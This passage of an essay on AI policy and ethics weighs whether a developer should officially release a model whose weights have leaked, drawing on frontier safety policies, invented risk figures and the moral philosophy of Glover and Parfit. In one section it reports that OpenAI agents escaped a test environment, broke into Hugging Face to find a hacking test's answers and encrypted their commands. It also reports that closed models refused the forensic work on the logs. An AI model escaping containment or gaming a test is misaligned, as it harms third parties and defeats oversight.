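Several leading safety policies allow for what other developers do. The table covers versions from 2025, and companies revise these policies often.

| Policy | What it allows for | Would another company's leaked model count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones | Unclear, since the other developer may have had safeguards that the leak bypassed |
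| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another company reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Arguably, since the safeguards include security against theft |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google's own measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Probably not, since a victim of theft may have adopted them |
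| Meta's Frontier AI Framework | The highest risk level is for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Probably, if attackers can get the leaked model to work |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Security duties do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights the public can download | Yes, on a literal reading |

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from the stronger measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It depends less on any one competitor's model, but some precautions still depend on what other companies do.

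OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the other model exists, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but a leaked copy may have no safeguards, so almost any filter would satisfy the condition. After a leak, the condition that matters is therefore the one about overall risk. OpenAI couldn't use the clause to weaken its safeguards after losing its own model, because the clause covers only other developers' models.

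Under the EU's Code, a company that signs must protect a model's weights until it securely deletes them or they become publicly available for download. If a leaked copy on a torrent counts as publicly available, a company that failed to protect its weights would no longer have to protect them. It would also no longer have to protect its less capable models, even if nobody had stolen those. The authorities could avoid this by counting only weights that a developer has deliberately published. But the literal reading has some justification for the less capable models, because thieves may have less reason to steal them once a better model is on a torrent.

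In most of these cases, an official release would make it much easier for a competitor to claim that the baseline had changed, because the competitor could point to a download page instead of arguing about a rumoured leak. Confirmation could have some of the same effect, especially under OpenAI's policy, which requires proof. This risk comes from the wording of the policies, and none of the companies seems to have lowered its safeguards because of a leak so far.

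### Fixed limits and better defences

A fixed limit on total risk would stop the gradual increase. With the limit of 0.09 harms a year used earlier, the regulator in the monthly example would refuse the thirteenth release because it would bring the total to 0.094. A leak that raised the total to 0.08 would leave only 0.01 for everyone else, so other developers would have to be more careful instead of less.

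The limit gives other developers a reason to oppose an official release, which would use up the remainder, but it also penalizes them for someone else's poor security. A regulator would have to decide who may use the remaining 0.01, and the first company to apply may not have the most useful model. The regulator would also need to estimate the total reasonably accurately, which is much harder than estimating what one model adds.

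Another reply is that the total need not keep rising, because defences improve too. Software companies fix flaws, email providers update their filters, and defenders use the new models themselves. Suppose each monthly release raises expected harm by 5%, but better defences then cut it by 3%. The total reaches 0.062 after a year, instead of 0.09, and takes almost three years to pass the limit. If defences cut it by 5% a month, the total falls slightly.

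Defences improve at different rates, however. A software company may fix a newly discovered flaw within days, while a hospital may keep running the unpatched version for years. Building the capacity to make vaccines quickly also takes years, and a better filter doesn't help someone if fake sexual images of them are already online. The average across these harms could fall while the most serious ones became more likely.

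## Whether low marginal harm justifies release

Suppose a developer finds that publishing its leaked model would add very little harm, even after allowing for later leaks and other companies' policies. The last step in the argument that a release changes nothing is to infer from this that the release is acceptable. Philosophers have debated that inference for fifty years, mostly with examples about weapons, stolen lunches and elections.

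### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In one example, a scientist is considering a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but reasons correctly that someone else will take the job. Glover thinks this argument is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He also points out that it would excuse a great deal, including working as a hired killer, since somebody else is always willing to do that.

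Some versions of the excuse make the mistake of judging an effect by its share of the whole problem. A donation that won't end world hunger may still save a life, and that life matters as much as it would if nobody else were hungry. A developer makes the same mistake if it dismisses 0.0125 extra harms a year because the leak already adds 0.03.

Other versions confuse the threshold at which an act has any effect with the threshold at which people can notice its effect. An extra vote for a candidate who is already winning by a thousand changes nothing. But during a power shortage, one electric heater might lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second. Nobody would notice that, yet enough heaters would make the blackout much longer. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No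 villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even though no villager could perceive what any one bandit did to them.

Access to a leaked model is more like the power shortage than the election. If 50 websites host the files, deleting any one copy would make almost no difference, but together the copies make the model easy to find.

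### Sharing responsibility with the leaker

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither changes the outcome, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. By the same reasoning, none of the 50 websites is excused by what the others did.

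Whether a developer joins them by publishing the files depends partly on its reasons. In another of Parfit's cases, X gives a man a fatal poison, and Y kills him before it takes effect. Y would have killed him even without the poison, so X and Y share responsibility for the death. In a third case, Y kills the poisoned man only because he is about to die and killing him painlessly will save someone else. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly. He looks for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the third case that group is X alone, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him.

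A developer that publishes only because of a leak resembles Y in the third case, but one that would have published anyway resembles Y in the second, so it shares responsibility even for harm that the leaked copy would have caused on its own. The test is harder to apply to leaks than to poisonings, because a criminal who uses the model could also have prevented the harm alone. The test also doesn't excuse a developer whose careless security allowed the leak, or cover the 0.0125 harms that would not have happened without the release.

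Some people would refuse to publish even if publishing did more good than harm, because they don't want to be the ones who spread a dangerous model. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that such a refusal may harm other people. He also doubts that causing harm is worse than knowingly allowing it, which weakens the defense of a developer that lets a leak spread and says it did nothing.

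Glover prefers to answer the weapons scientist by looking for side effects. Turning the job down on principle may help to discredit the work, and the scientist could do something more useful instead. Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough to condemn taking the job. When a developer releases or confirms leaked weights, one side effect is that it encourages future leakers.

People may also use the argument dishonestly. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for philosophy students, describes the worry that people would "rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior" if they believed that harmless exceptions were allowed. Glover replies that someone can act on such a belief while keeping it secret. A developer that publishes a model can't do that, because its competitors will see the release and use the same reasoning. A developer that stands to profit from publishing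 also has a motive to underestimate the harm, so someone else should check its estimate.

### Tiny chances and trivial harms

Parfit argues that people wrongly ignore very small chances when the stakes are high or when they take the chance many times. A nuclear engineer may be able to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people. If there are many reactors with many parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon.

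Suppose that publishing a leaked model adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people. That is ten expected deaths a year, or 200 if 20 developers each take the same risk. But nobody can measure a change that small, and even the laboratory trial with novices could easily have missed a far larger one. Opponents of a release can suggest a tiny chance that it leads to disaster, while supporters can suggest a tiny chance that it helps a scientist prevent one. These chances deserve weight only if there is some reason to think one is larger than the other.

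Trivial harms to many people are easier to overlook. If a published voice model makes 10 million people each spend an extra ten seconds a year on scam calls, they lose about 28,000 hours in total. Each person loses very little, so a count of serious harms would be zero. But 100 such releases would take almost 17 minutes a year from each person.

In Parfit's example, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse, and the victims end up in agony. He argues that each torturer acts wrongly. He is less certain about a lone torturer who presses the button once when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. He leans towards calling this wrong too, but he knows many people who disagree. Glover leans the other way in a similar case, in which only one person ignores an appeal to save electricity. Their disagreement matters for an isolated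 release of an old model, but much less for an industry that publishes one model after another.

These arguments show that a small harm still counts, but not that it is always decisive. A developer may have good reasons to accept a small harm.

### Counting benefits from the same baseline

Kapoor and colleagues' six-step framework for assessing open models leaves out benefits, but they describe them elsewhere in their paper. Researchers need weights for several kinds of work on how models function and how to make them safe. Some studies need a model without safety filters, such as a study that simulated how people behave online, including how they abuse one another. Companies also regularly retire closed models, so researchers can't repeat experiments that used them. With open weights, researchers can keep the exact version they used.

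A leaked copy already provides some of the benefits of an official release, since hobbyists and some independent researchers will study it whatever the developer does. An official release most benefits people who would not use the leaked copy because they obey the law.

Suppose a university laboratory wants to find weaknesses in a leaked model, and a criminal gang wants to use it for fraud. The gang can have the model running within days. The laboratory's lawyers forbid anyone to download it, and its funders would ask where the files came from. An official release would give the gang almost nothing new, but it would let the laboratory study the model.

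In the invented example so far, defenders gain nothing from a release. Suppose instead that, of 200 laboratories that could use the model to prevent harm, only 10 would use the leaked copy but 130 would use an official one. If each of the 120 additional laboratories has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a serious harm each year, the release prevents 0.024 harms a year, almost twice the 0.0125 it adds.

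That comparison assumes there is no equally good open model. If there is one, the release adds no harm, but it also adds less benefit, because the laboratories can do much of their work with the other model. Suppose only a quarter of the benefit depends on the released model.

| | No comparable open model | Equally able open model available |
|---|---|---|
| Harms prevented a year | 0.024 | 0.006 |
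| Harms added a year | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Net harms prevented | 0.0115 | 0.006 |

Either side could get a favorable result by using one baseline for benefits and another for harms. An advocate of release could take the benefit from the first column and the harm from the second, and conclude that publishing prevents 0.024 harms and causes none. An opponent could do the reverse and conclude that publishing causes 0.0065 more harms than it prevents.

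Releasing a model can still have benefits after better models appear. As a model ages, the harm from publishing it tends to fall faster than its value for reproducing results, because a fraudster can use any model that writes good scams, while a scientist repeating a 2025 experiment needs the model from 2025. The leaked copy may preserve a retired model for a while, but only if people keep sharing it and can tell which version it is.

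An unfinished checkpoint would be much less useful for this. If Numbat is genuine, outsiders have no published experiments on it to repeat. They could still learn something from it. Kapoor and colleagues note that access to checkpoints has made a wide range of research possible, but they also warn that weights alone are not enough for some work. Researchers need a model's training data, for example, to trace its biases to their source.

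### Hugging Face's investigation

The best recent example of defenders benefiting from open weights is the break-in at Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026. The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to a hacking test, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the models' actions, according to the company's technical report, quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

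The investigators wanted AI to help them read the logs, which were full of real attack commands. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines, and it deciphered most of the attacker's encrypted commands. Hugging Face estimates that AI did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

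OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had started this work with open models before the two companies' security teams made contact. SANS, which trains security professionals, now advises organisations to test a suitable open-weight model before they need one, rather than rely on a closed provider to grant an exception.

The case is good evidence that a capable open model helps defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing a leaked one. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence on 16 June, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, so the investigators had a lawful model when the attack began three weeks later. If a closed model of similar ability had leaked that spring, its developer could have done little to help this investigation by publishing it.

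If the leaked model had been the only one available, an official release might have provided nearly all of the benefit. A company would be reckless to run a stranger's files during a break-in, and Hugging Face also has to handle other developers' takedown requests.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in presenting the episode this way. Even so, it says the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed developers could also fix part of the problem by giving investigators access to versions with fewer refusals, though they would then have to send the attacker's data to another company.

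### Vetted access, delay and information without weights

A developer should compare publishing with its other options, not only with doing nothing. Parfit imagines that four people are enough to rescue 100 trapped miners, and that a fifth could either join them or save ten other people. Joining would do no harm, but the fifth should save the ten. Similarly, a release that does more good than harm may still be worse than another option.

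*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes several options between open and closed release for powerful models. One is to let only researchers with verified credentials download the weights, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Another is a sandbox where researchers can experiment with a model without getting the weights. Both cost money to run and supervise.

The main weakness of vetted downloads is that someone may leak the files, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. This matters less if the weights have already leaked, unless the official weights are better than the leaked copy, for instance because the copy is quantised. In that case, a sandbox is safer. But a sandbox on the developer's machines would not have suited Hugging Face's investigators, and a sandbox would preserve a retired model only for as long as the developer kept it running.

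Delaying a release reduces the harm if open models are catching up. But it also postpones the benefits, and defenders may need the model most in the first weeks, when criminals are learning to use the leaked copy. A developer can avoid some of this delay by giving the model to vetted laboratories first and publishing it later.

In the invented example, suppose that an equally capable open model will arrive in four months, and that vetting would reach 80 of the 120 laboratories without helping any misusers. Over the first year, the options compare as follows.

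| Option | Harms prevented | Harms added | Net harms prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.0120 | 0.0042 | 0.0078 |
| Publish after four months | 0.0040 | 0 | 0.0040 |
| Vetted laboratories only | 0.0080 | 0 | 0.0080 |
| Vetted laboratories now, publish after four months | 0.0093 | 0 | 0.0093 |

The combination does best if vetting reaches at least about 58 of the 120 laboratories in those four months. If it reaches fewer, publishing immediately would do better. Meta received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA, so a developer that reviews applications one at a time could easily miss that target. Small, little-known laboratories would probably wait longest.

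The developer can also publish information about the model without releasing the weights. Test results would help defenders prepare, and a tool for recognising the model's output would help investigators. Some information, such as a description of the training data, can be more useful to researchers than the weights. The developer would have to leave out anything that makes the leaked copy easier to run, and describing the model may confirm that the leak is real.
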